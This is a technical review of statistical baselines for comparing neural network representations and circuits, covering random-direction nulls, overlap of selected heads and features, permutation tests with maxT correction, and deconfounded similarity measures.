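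### Random directions, subspaces and dictionaries

Other claims concern directions in activation space, such as one that separates true statements from false ones. Papers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. The null baseline is the cosine between a fixed direction and one drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. The random direction's squared cosines with any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages 0 because opposite directions are equally likely, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

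For two random subspaces of r and s dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between them add up to rs/d on average. This has the same form as K²/N because picking K coordinate axes out of N is a special case of picking a subspace. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.024. The same Wachter formula that gave the largest canonical correlation predicts a cosine of about 0.31 for their best-aligned pair of directions, so the smallest angle between two subspaces needs its own baseline.

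Searching for the best match in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which often has tens of thousands of features, also inflates cosines. If an analyst compares one feature with M unrelated features in d dimensions and keeps the highest cosine, the expected result is roughly √((2 ln M)/d). For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, a more exact calculation gives about 0.08, four times the standard deviation of a single random cosine. That is still small, but the inflation grows when features occupy fewer dimensions. If they were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, the average best match would be about 0.5.

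Matching features by the correlation of their activations has the same problem, except that the size of chance matches depends on the number of inputs instead of the number of dimensions. A feature's best match among 16,384 unrelated features would correlate with it at about 0.13 over 1,000 independent inputs and about 0.4 over 100. As with the paired Gemma features, the null baseline has to include the same search for the best match, either on shuffled inputs or on a dictionary of random directions with the same covariance.

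### When activations share a dominant direction

Uniformly random directions are a poor model of directions estimated from activations. Researchers often estimate a direction by subtracting the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for another. If the labels are meaningless, the difference is sampling noise, which is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Two directions estimated from meaningless labels therefore tend to align with the same few high-variance directions, although their signs are random.

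The size of the effect follows from the covariance. If two independent noise vectors have variance λᵢ along principal direction i, their dot product has a mean square of Σλᵢ², and each has an average squared length of Σλᵢ. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

The typical chance cosine is 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, instead of the isotropic value of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 16, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.25, sixteen times the isotropic value.

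Pandey reports the cosine between the sycophancy and lying directions in six models, with a permutation null for each. The table adds the isotropic threshold, 1.645/√d.

| Model | Observed cosine | Isotropic null, 95th percentile | Permutation null, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
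| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Llama's cosine of 0.437 is 28 standard deviations above 0 under the isotropic null, but only 0.06 above the 95th percentile of the permutation null. The permutation thresholds are about what we would expect if the effective dimension were roughly 10 to 40, although the models are thousands of units wide. All six results still exceed their permutation thresholds, but the evidence for a common direction in Llama and Phi-4 is much weaker than it appears under the isotropic null.

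A shared average causes a related problem. Some neurons are highly active for every input, so average activations for any two concepts can have a high cosine unless the analyst first subtracts the shared average. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, measured this effect in models that process both sound and text. They compared activations for audio clips, such as an angry voice, with activations for descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry". They then split the variance in cosine similarity between the effect of matching labels and the effect of some labels being similar to everything. The second effect accounted for 88% to 100% of the variance, and even high cosines barely separated matching from mismatching pairs.

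### When the uniform null is too easy to beat

Components have the same problem as directions, because some of them score highly on almost any task. If component i makes each task's list with probability pᵢ, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_i p_i^2=\frac{K^2}{N_{\mathrm{eff}}},\qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i p_i)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

N_eff, the effective number of candidates, is the participation ratio of the selection probabilities. If each task's 34 heads come with equal probability from the last quarter of Qwen3-8B's layers, N_eff is 288 and the expected overlap rises from 1 to 4. An expected overlap of 25 would require both sets to come in the same way from a shared pool of only 46 heads.

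Pandey used a layer-stratified permutation to test whether concentration in particular layers could explain the overlap. It shuffles the heads within each layer, so each task keeps its number of top heads per layer. If the two tasks select a and b heads from a layer of m heads, that layer contributes ab/m to the expected overlap. In all eight models that Pandey tested this way, the observed overlap had a p-value below 0.0001, the smallest result that 10,000 shuffles can give.

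Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey excluded from the main analysis, shows why a chance baseline should account for layers. Its top 15 heads for sycophancy and top 15 for lying had 8 in common, 70 times the overlap expected from drawing heads uniformly across the model. But heads in the first layer had outputs about 100 times as large as those elsewhere and dominated both rankings. If all 15 heads for each task were drawn at random from that layer's 32, the expected overlap would be 15²/32, or about 7. The shared heads also wrote in nearly unrelated directions for the two tasks, with an average cosine of 0.06 over the top 20.

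Stratifying by layer does not account for individual heads that respond strongly to any contrast between prompts, so Pandey also compared unrelated tasks. Sentiment and topic contrasts gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, even though they involve no judgement of correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy shared 13 of 15 top heads with a question-answering task that required such a judgement, and 5 of 15 once Pandey removed the judgement from the task. This control supports the main comparison but weakens a secondary one, between sycophancy and explicitly instructed lying. Those two shared only 6 of 15 top heads in Gemma-2-2B, about as many as sycophancy shared with the task that required no judgement of correctness.

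The gap between the overlap expected from uniform chance and the overlap with an unrelated task is larger for sparse-autoencoder features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 features that respond most to sycophancy and the 100 that respond most to lying have 41 in common. With 65,536 features, uniform chance predicts 0.15, so the overlap is 269 times chance. But a movie-review sentiment task shares 24 of its top 100 features with sycophancy and 32 with lying, so the overlap of 41 is only 1.3 to 1.7 times those overlaps. Pandey therefore describes the shared features as responding to evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

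With enough neurons, the sets selected for almost any two tasks overlap more than uniform chance predicts. Lin and colleagues selected the 100 or 200 neurons most distinctive of each label in audio and in text, out of more than half a million in Qwen2.5-Omni. For every label, the overlap between the audio and text sets had a hypergeometric p-value below 10⁻²⁹. They treated this as a precondition, then used random reassignments of the labels to test whether matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones. Matching labels shared significantly more in all nine combinations of model and task they could test. They could not test gender because two labels allow only two assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5.

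The choice of baseline can also change whether circuits look shared or separate. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Tasks within a domain, such as social reasoning or formal reasoning, overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks from different domains by 3.0%. Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct, and most of them are, but the 3.0% overlap is still about 60 times the chance Jaccard index of 0.05% for sets of this size. The fourfold difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap is better evidence of specialisation than a comparison of either number with uniform chance.

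### Ties between scores

Selection procedures can create overlap even when the same components do not tend to matter. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with a sparse one, in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. For each network, they counted the connections through every head in the extracted circuit and listed the ten heads with the highest counts. The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on proofs that both networks solved and 0.55 on near misses. Lists of ten heads drawn uniformly at random would average about 0.005.

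However, many heads had equal counts. The selection rule broke ties by the software's numbering of the heads, so it tended to put the same heads in both lists. If every head had the same score, this rule would give two unrelated networks a Jaccard index of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the index fell to about 0.03 on both sets of proofs. A separate analysis based on individual weights had no ties at the cutoff, and its average was 0.00585, against a uniform baseline of 0.00534.

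Sheng and Fu also grouped the connections between components by layer and type. On solved proofs, the top ten groups in the two networks had a Jaccard index of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a baseline that drew groups at random but favoured those with high scores. On near misses, the figures were 0.142 and 0.137. Neither difference was significant, but they note that failing to reject a null does not show that two quantities are equal. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap on solved proofs was higher than the baseline average.

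Even a comparison of repeated extractions from the same network needs a baseline. The top-ten lists had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 at 75% sparsity. By the density formula, two random lists of ten would match that baseline if there were only 11 or 12 groups to choose from. The rankings of the groups agreed better than chance, so the extraction was more repeatable than the top-ten overlap could show.

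### Few large components or many small ones

The number of candidates explains much of the difference between component-level and neuron-level overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by Li and Subramani (2026). They extracted circuits for six tasks, including two-digit addition and school science questions, from five models. Component-level circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, while neuron-level circuits were made of individual neurons inside those blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, component-level circuits for different tasks had Jaccard indices of 0.62 to 1.00. Neuron-level circuits had indices of at most 0.19 in any model, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, which reached 0.35 to 0.56.

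Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, and a circuit contains about a tenth of them, so two circuits drawn uniformly at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. But MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the two Gemma models' circuits, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 blocks out of 26 would share 18.6 on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.73. With 24 blocks each, the index would be 0.86. The observed range of 0.62 to 1.00 is therefore about what a null matched on component type would give.

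The circuits share few neurons, but more than uniform chance predicts. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for evaluating true-or-false logical expressions has about 2,860 neurons, and the other tasks' circuits have about 2,040 on average. If these were drawn uniformly at random from the model's 239,616 neurons, they would have about 24 in common. Li and Subramani found an average of 77, about three times as many. By contrast, the high overlap between components is close to a suitable chance level.

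Overlap also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate each component's effect. Across the five models, circuits found for the same task by different methods had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found for different tasks by the same method averaged 0.56. High overlap between tasks can therefore reflect which components a method tends to favour. In Pandey's results for Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by how much their output changes gave 21 shared heads out of 32. Ranking them by swapping each head's activation between prompts gave 3 out of 15, a proportion less than a third as large, though still more than the 0.2 shared heads that chance predicts.

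### From shared components to a shared mechanism

An overlap that exceeds a well-matched null shows that the same components are selected for two tasks more often than their layers, types and general activity would explain. The tasks share a mechanism only if both also depend on those components and the components do the same thing in each.

To test whether each task depends on its own circuit, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. At the component level, with one of their two scoring methods, a task lost 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. For neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. The components in the overlapping circuits matter, but many of them matter for all the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks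 and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which attention heads commonly do regardless of the task.

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared sycophancy heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The result also means that a head can rank near the top for the factual contrast without the model needing it for the factual judgement. The model may have other routes to a factual answer when these heads are missing. However, Pandey also traced the effects of individual connections between heads, and these correlated at 0.99 between sycophancy and factual lying, which supports a common role.

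Shared heads can also carry different information. Models use some of the same heads for agreement with opinions as for sycophancy about facts, but the opinion-agreement direction has a cosine below 0.14 with the factual-correctness direction in every model Pandey tested. Under an isotropic null in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.14 would be nine standard deviations from zero and would count as a relationship. The permutation thresholds for the sycophancy and lying directions suggest that 0.14 is well within the range expected by chance.

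Uniform chance is not the relevant baseline for comparing a model before and after further training. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, looking for heads that control whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory. The Jaccard index for the top heads was 0.60 to 0.82, with hypergeometric p-values of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But tuning starts from the base model's weights, so few people would expect the two lists to be independent. Pandere and colleagues instead based their verdict on thresholds they had set in advance, counting overlap above 0.6 as preserved and below 0.3 as rewired. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt reduced the base models' reliance on false context by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads from the later layers had almost no effect.

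Low overlap is equally hard to interpret. Renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change a transformer's function, so two separately trained networks can use the same mechanism in heads with different numbers. In one proof task that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the ordinary and sparse networks used different components to follow the same broad path from reading the premises to writing the answer.

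Different circuits within one network can also be partly interchangeable. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks were formal, such as grammar, and half were functional, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for the formal tasks overlapped little, even with one another. Hanna and colleagues then disabled everything outside one task's circuit and measured how well the remainder performed another task. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than they performed functional tasks, a similarity that was not visible in the overlap scores.

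## Permutation tests and the correction for searching over layers

The chance-level formulas for CKA, canonical correlation and overlap mostly give an average. To judge a single result, an analyst also needs to know how far chance scores spread above that average and to correct for any search that led to the result. A permutation test does both by recomputing the score many times with the inputs mismatched. It works for any similarity score, including those without a known chance-level formula.

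### The procedure

Take two representation matrices, X and Y, whose rows correspond to the same n inputs.

1. Compute the score for the correct pairing, s_obs.
2. Leave X alone and put the rows of Y in random order.
3. Recompute the score in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new random order each time.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s_obs. If there are b of them, the p-value is

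$$p=\frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

Permutation tests take little compute for CKA, RSA and mKNN, because all three start from an n by n table for each network and shuffling the inputs only reorders the entries of one table. Gröger and colleagues found that 200 shuffles on an old consumer graphics card took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mKNN. At that rate, testing all 768 pairs between a 24-layer and a 32-layer model takes about 15 seconds for linear CKA and 40 seconds for mKNN. Canonical correlation is slower because each shuffle needs a new matrix decomposition.

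### Why the p-value adds one

The formula counts the correct pairing as one of the K + 1 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which is about 0.005 with K = 200 shuffles and 0.001 with K = 1,000.

Many analysts instead report b/K as an estimate of how often chance would match the observed score. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. If X and Y are unrelated, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. The probability that b/K is at most 0.05 is therefore 2/21 (9.5%) with 20 shuffles and 11/201 (5.5%) with 200.

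That hardly matters for a single test with 200 shuffles, but a lot for many tests. A p-value of 0 stays at 0 under any correction for multiple testing, and b/K equals 0 by chance once in every K + 1 tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example from genetics, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 inactive genes give about 30 p-values of 0. Testing 768 unrelated layer pairs with 200 shuffles each would give about four.

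The floor on the p-value also limits how many comparisons a study can correct for. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) used 1,000 shuffles for each of 32 registered comparisons between text and video representations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0016, and the smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can give, 1/1,001, is below that. Correcting for all 5,218 layer pairs that the paper scored would require more than 100,000 shuffles per pair.

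### Exchangeability

If nothing connects the rows of X to the rows of Y, the correct pairing is another random pairing. The observed score and the K shuffled scores are then exchangeable, so the observed score is equally likely to hold any rank among them, and a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample, and it holds for any layer width. Tied scores only make the test more conservative.

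Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out a gap in the usual justification for permutation tests, which is that shuffled datasets are rearrangements of the same data and so aren't independent draws from a null distribution. They prove that the test is still valid if the allowed shuffles form a group, meaning that they include leaving the data unchanged, the reverse of every allowed shuffle, and the result of any two allowed shuffles in a row.

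The set of all shuffles is a group, as the guarantee requires, but some restricted sets that look like improvements are not. For example, an analyst might exclude shuffles that leave any input with its correct partner, to keep real matches out of the null. Two of the remaining shuffles in a row can return an input to its original place, so with more than three inputs the set is not a group and the guarantee no longer applies. This exclusion would change little with 1,000 inputs, because a random shuffle leaves only one of them in place on average. A more harmful restriction is to use only "balanced" permutations, as some researchers have done when comparing two groups of observations. Hemerik and Goeman cite work showing that this gives too many false positives.

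### The calibrated score

A p-value measures evidence that a relationship exists, but readers usually want to know how strong it is. Gröger and colleagues therefore rescale the score. They choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and sort the observed and shuffled scores together. The threshold τ is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201, so at most ten scores lie above it. The calibrated score is

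$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s_max is the highest value the score can take, usually 1. If the threshold is 0.80 and the observed score is 0.85, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1.

These numbers come from the earlier example of two layers with 4,096 units, 1,000 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, so here calibration undoes the compression of CKA's scale and recovers the true value. The calibrated score is close to the true value only when the threshold is barely above the average chance score. With 20 inputs, chance scores vary widely, and a true CKA of 0.30 would give a calibrated score of about 0.20.

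The calibrated score also depends on α. In the example with 20 inputs, it would be about 0.22 at α = 0.10 and 0.15 at α = 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, the choice of α makes almost no difference to CKA. A smaller α also needs more shuffles, since the threshold for α = 0.01 with 200 shuffles is the third-highest of 201 scores and will vary between runs. Gröger and colleagues recommend reporting the p-value alongside the calibrated score because the p-value doesn't depend on α.

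Calibrated scores from different measures have the same zero and maximum, but the values in between are not comparable across measures. Suppose one analyst reports a squared correlation of 0.25 with a threshold of 0.04, and another reports its square root, 0.5, with a threshold of 0.2. Their p-values are identical because taking square roots preserves the order of the scores, but their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.38.

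Gröger and colleagues tried other ways to use the shuffled scores. Subtracting the average shuffled score from the observed score worked, as did dividing that difference by the distance from the average to the maximum. Converting the observed score to a number of standard deviations above the average was less reliable when the shuffled scores were skewed.

### Why the best layer pair scores high by chance

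Suppose an analyst scores M pairs of layers, one from model A and one from model B, and reports the maximum. Each chance score has mean μ and a spread of about σ, in the sense that the probability of exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of the M scores does so is at most M times as large. This bound falls below 1 only once t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), and integrating it gives

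$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big]\le \mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

Gröger and colleagues use this argument because it doesn't require the pairs to be independent. The bound grows slowly with M, and the effect of the search depends mainly on σ. For debiased CKA, σ depends almost entirely on the number of inputs. The table gives the expected best score between unrelated models, assuming independent pairs and roughly normal scatter.

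| Layer pairs searched | 20 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.0015 |
| 768 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 16,384 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

The similarity between neighbouring layers lowers these figures, and skewed scatter raises them. If a single direction dominates every layer, the best score among 768 pairs with 1,000 inputs would be closer to 0.01. Either way, searching over layers is a serious problem for debiased CKA with 20 inputs and a minor one with 1,000. The same is true of mKNN. With 1,024 inputs and 10 neighbours, the search would raise the chance score only from 0.010 to about 0.013, or somewhat higher if the data contain hubs.

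### One shuffle for all layers

Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best score doesn't correct for the search over layers. At the 5% level, about 38 of 768 unrelated pairs exceed their own thresholds, and taking the best score selects the most extreme of them. With 20 inputs, the best separately calibrated score would average about 0.13, even for unrelated models.

The remedy is to run the permutation test on the maximum score over layers. This method is called maxT, and *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* attributes it to the statisticians Westfall and Young.

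1. Score every layer pair with the correct pairing and record the highest score.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of model B.
3. Score every layer pair again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, then compute the p-value and calibrated score from the recorded maxima.

Each permutation must shuffle every layer of model B in the same way because the layers are related. If layers 5 and 6 are nearly identical, searching both gives little more chance of finding a high score than searching one. A common shuffle keeps them nearly identical, so the shuffled maxima come from the same effective number of layers as the observed maximum. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers look independent, which would usually set the threshold too high and hide real similarity.

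Brain-imaging researchers have long used this method to test thousands of locations at once. The paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that it works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so controlling the maximum controls the chance of any false positive in the set. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* notes that a single threshold can apply to the entire map, so a grid of layer-by-layer scores needs only one. For 768 independent pairs and 20 inputs, this threshold would be about 0.29 for debiased CKA, and weaker relationships would usually go undetected.

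The method also needs far fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction because it produces one p-value for the whole search. Gröger and colleagues write that nobody had applied it to representational similarity before. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since used it, with the same shuffling scheme for every similarity measure in the paper.

### Tests on synthetic data

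Gröger and colleagues tested their method on generated pairs of unrelated tables, for which the correct score is 0. The tables had 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, with values drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions, and the tests used 200 shuffles at the 5% level. With n rows and d columns, the formula d/(n + d) predicts chance levels for linear CKA between 0.03 and 0.94 over this range. The uncalibrated scores rose with width as expected, while the calibrated scores stayed at 0. RSA stayed near 0 even without calibration, because it correlates dissimilarities after subtracting their average.

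The false-positive rate was at or below 5% in every configuration, as exchangeability guarantees. Power was measured by adding a shared signal to both tables, and the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in a single direction. When the noise was strong enough to hide the signal, uncalibrated scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly 0.

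In a comparison with 1,024 rows, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, both with and without a shared signal. This is expected because both methods remove the same chance level, and debiased CKA does so without shuffling. Calibration is more useful for scores that lack such a correction, as long as their chance level is below their maximum. When a layer spans the sample space, the chance level of canonical correlation equals its maximum, so the calibrated score is 0/0.

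To test the search over layers, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers of independent noise, each layer eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, even when they calibrated each pair of layers separately, but it stayed flat when they calibrated the maximum. The effect of depth should be small next to that of width. At this ratio of width to inputs, the chance level is already 0.89. With 128 inputs, going from 2 to 128 layers would add only about 0.004, or 0.03 after rescaling to the calibrated range.

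They also repeated the calibration with 50 random seeds to see how many shuffles it needs, and they recommend at least 200. The threshold settled by about 50 shuffles. Calibrated scores of unrelated data occasionally spiked with fewer than 50 shuffles and converged to about 0 between 100 and 200.

### When layers have different chance levels

The maxT threshold controls false positives, but the calibrated maximum can be a poor measure of how similar two models are. Shi and colleagues show that using it can reverse the order of two model pairs. They expect the threshold to lie close to the highest chance level among the layer pairs searched, even if the best match is at a different layer pair. For ordinary CKA, chance levels differ between layers because they depend on the participation ratio.

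The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level of the layer pair with that score | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Largest chance level of any layer pair | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Score rescaled from the pair's own chance level | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The larger models are more similar at their best-matching layers. Their calibrated maximum is lower only because an unrelated pair of layers has a high chance level. A plot of calibrated CKA against model size could therefore show similarity falling with size when it was actually rising. This affects how to interpret Gröger and colleagues' re-test of published trends.

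The problem disappears if every layer pair has the same chance level, as with mKNN and debiased CKA. An analyst searching over layers with CKA should therefore apply maxT to the debiased version.

Westfall and Young's other method, minP, converts each score to a p-value and uses the smallest as the statistic. This also makes layers with different chance levels comparable, but it needs many more shuffles. With 768 independent pairs and 200 shuffles, some pair would reach the lowest possible p-value, 1/201, in nearly every shuffle, so the statistic would hardly ever distinguish real similarity from chance.

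### Inputs that come in groups

Exchangeability fails when the inputs are not independent, as with frames from the same video or tokens from the same passage. Suppose an analyst compares two networks on 1,000 tokens from ten passages, and each network's activations vary along one direction that is constant within a passage. If the two networks' passage values are unrelated, CKA is the squared correlation between two sets of ten random numbers, which averages 0.11. A full shuffle scatters each passage's tokens, so the shuffled scores average 0.001 and the significance threshold is about 0.004. The analyst would wrongly find a significant relationship about 86% of the time.

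Shuffling whole passages fixes this, because the shuffled scores then vary as much as the real score would by chance. The passages must be equally long; if they aren't, the analyst can average each one to a single row. Testing a claim about differences within a passage requires shuffling within passages instead, as with probe labels. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes both kinds of restricted shuffle, and *Multi-level block permutation* extends them to groups nested within groups.

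Restricted shuffles control false positives even when the dependence is strong, but they reduce power somewhat. The loss can be severe when there are few groups. Four passages can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. With three passages it is 1/6, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

### Significant and large are different

With enough inputs, a permutation test detects relationships too weak to matter. A debiased CKA of 0.05 is less than one standard deviation above chance with 20 inputs, but 7 standard deviations above with 200 and 35 with 1,000. With 200 inputs, the p-value is already likely to be the smallest that the number of permutations allows.

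A high similarity score with a tiny p-value may still not support the intended claim. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained pairs of networks to communicate about images in an invented code. The sender refines its messages using its own message-reading module as a stand-in for the receiver's, so the researchers checked how similarly the two modules represent messages. CKA was 0.92 to 0.97 on four image datasets, compared with an average of 0.003 to 0.006 over 1,000 shuffles. They report p < 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 shuffles allow.

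The low shuffled averages rule out finite-sample bias as an explanation for the high CKA. But as Samiei and colleagues acknowledge, a high CKA doesn't establish that the two modules would make the same decisions, especially on harder images than those used in training. Both modules also read the same messages, and almost any module could produce similar representations for messages that share most of their symbols. Comparing two untrained modules on these messages would show how much of the 0.92 to 0.97 comes from the messages themselves.

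### Removing similarity that comes from the inputs

Shuffling cannot separate what two networks have learned from what the inputs already have in common. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and compared their first layers on 20 small photographs. The CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs.

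Gröger and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they fed the same Gaussian inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at 0. The kind of input probably explains the difference. If two random linear layers of width d receive inputs with m independent, equally variable dimensions, their CKA on unlimited data is about d/(m + d), which is the noise formula with m in place of n. This is close to 0 only when m is much larger than d. Photographs have thousands of pixels, but most of their variance lies along far fewer directions, so even random layers preserve much of the same geometry.

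Cui and colleagues use regression to remove this shared geometry. Let G₀ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs, such as dot products between their pixels, and G the corresponding table for one network's layer. They fit

$$G=\alpha\,G_0+E,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}G_{0,ij}\,G_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}G_{0,ij}^2}$$

and keep the remainder, G − α̂G₀. If α̂ is 0.8, two photographs with an input similarity of 0.5 and a layer similarity of 0.6 keep a similarity of 0.2. After doing this for both networks, the analyst computes CKA between the two remainders. (CKA needs tables without negative eigenvalues, so Cui and colleagues remove any that the subtraction creates and rescale the rest.) For RSA, they do the same with distances and then take the rank correlation.

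In the ResNet example, the correction lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 for the random networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks score higher, as expected. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many comparisons scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks of layers, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, all 50 comparisons scored above the range with corrected CKA, and none did with ordinary CKA. Beyond the fourth block, none did with any method. They suggest that the deeper layers really differ because the two datasets contain different classes of images.

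The correction helps most when the scores being compared come from different datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in that language. They expected lower similarity for languages further from English, which dominated the original training data. Ordinary CKA tended to be higher for those languages, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between CKA and the languages' similarity to English, but the correlation was 0.72 after the correction. For comparisons on a single dataset, they expect ordinary and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions.

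The regression assumes that input similarity contributes linearly and additively to layer similarity. Adding higher-order terms did not improve the fit, but Cui and colleagues accept that the assumption may be less accurate in deeper layers, where the correction also helped less. Regressing out the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's helped in deep layers, but it discards whatever the earlier layers had computed. The method also assumes that input similarity is a nuisance, so a neuroscientist studying how faithfully a brain area preserves the structure of images would be removing what they want to measure.

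The regression also does not correct finite-sample bias, because the final step uses ordinary CKA. With 20 photographs, two unrelated tables with a participation ratio of 8 would have an expected CKA of 8/19, or 0.42, by chance. The 0.43 that remains between the two random ResNets could therefore be mostly chance. Shuffling the inputs in one of the two remainder tables and recomputing CKA would approximately test this.

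## Brain recordings and the two directions of bias

Brains are harder than networks to compare with a similarity score. Scanner time is expensive, so a participant sees hundreds or a few thousand images, whereas a network can process a million. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, so the representation matrix often has more columns than rows, and this biases ordinary CKA upward. The columns are also a poor sample of the brain area. A study with electrodes might record 100 of the many millions of neurons in a cortical area, and a single voxel averages over tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons (Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, 2024, *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*). Recording too few neurons biases CKA downward, and the usual debiasing does not correct for that.

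### The same photographs in brains and networks

Murphy and colleagues measured the upward bias in recordings from THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. They used fMRI data from three people for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which records magnetic fields outside the head, from three people for 1,854 images. Each image showed a different kind of object. They ran the same images through ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the visual system, which had ranked highest on Brain-Score.

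They compared each network layer with V1, the first visual area of the cortex (839 to 1,104 voxels per person), and with signals from 39 MEG sensors at the back of the head, averaged from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. Each comparison used the recordings in their original order, the same recordings with their rows shuffled, and a table of random numbers of the same size.

| Brain data | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
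|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| Shuffled recordings | Rises across layers | About 0 |
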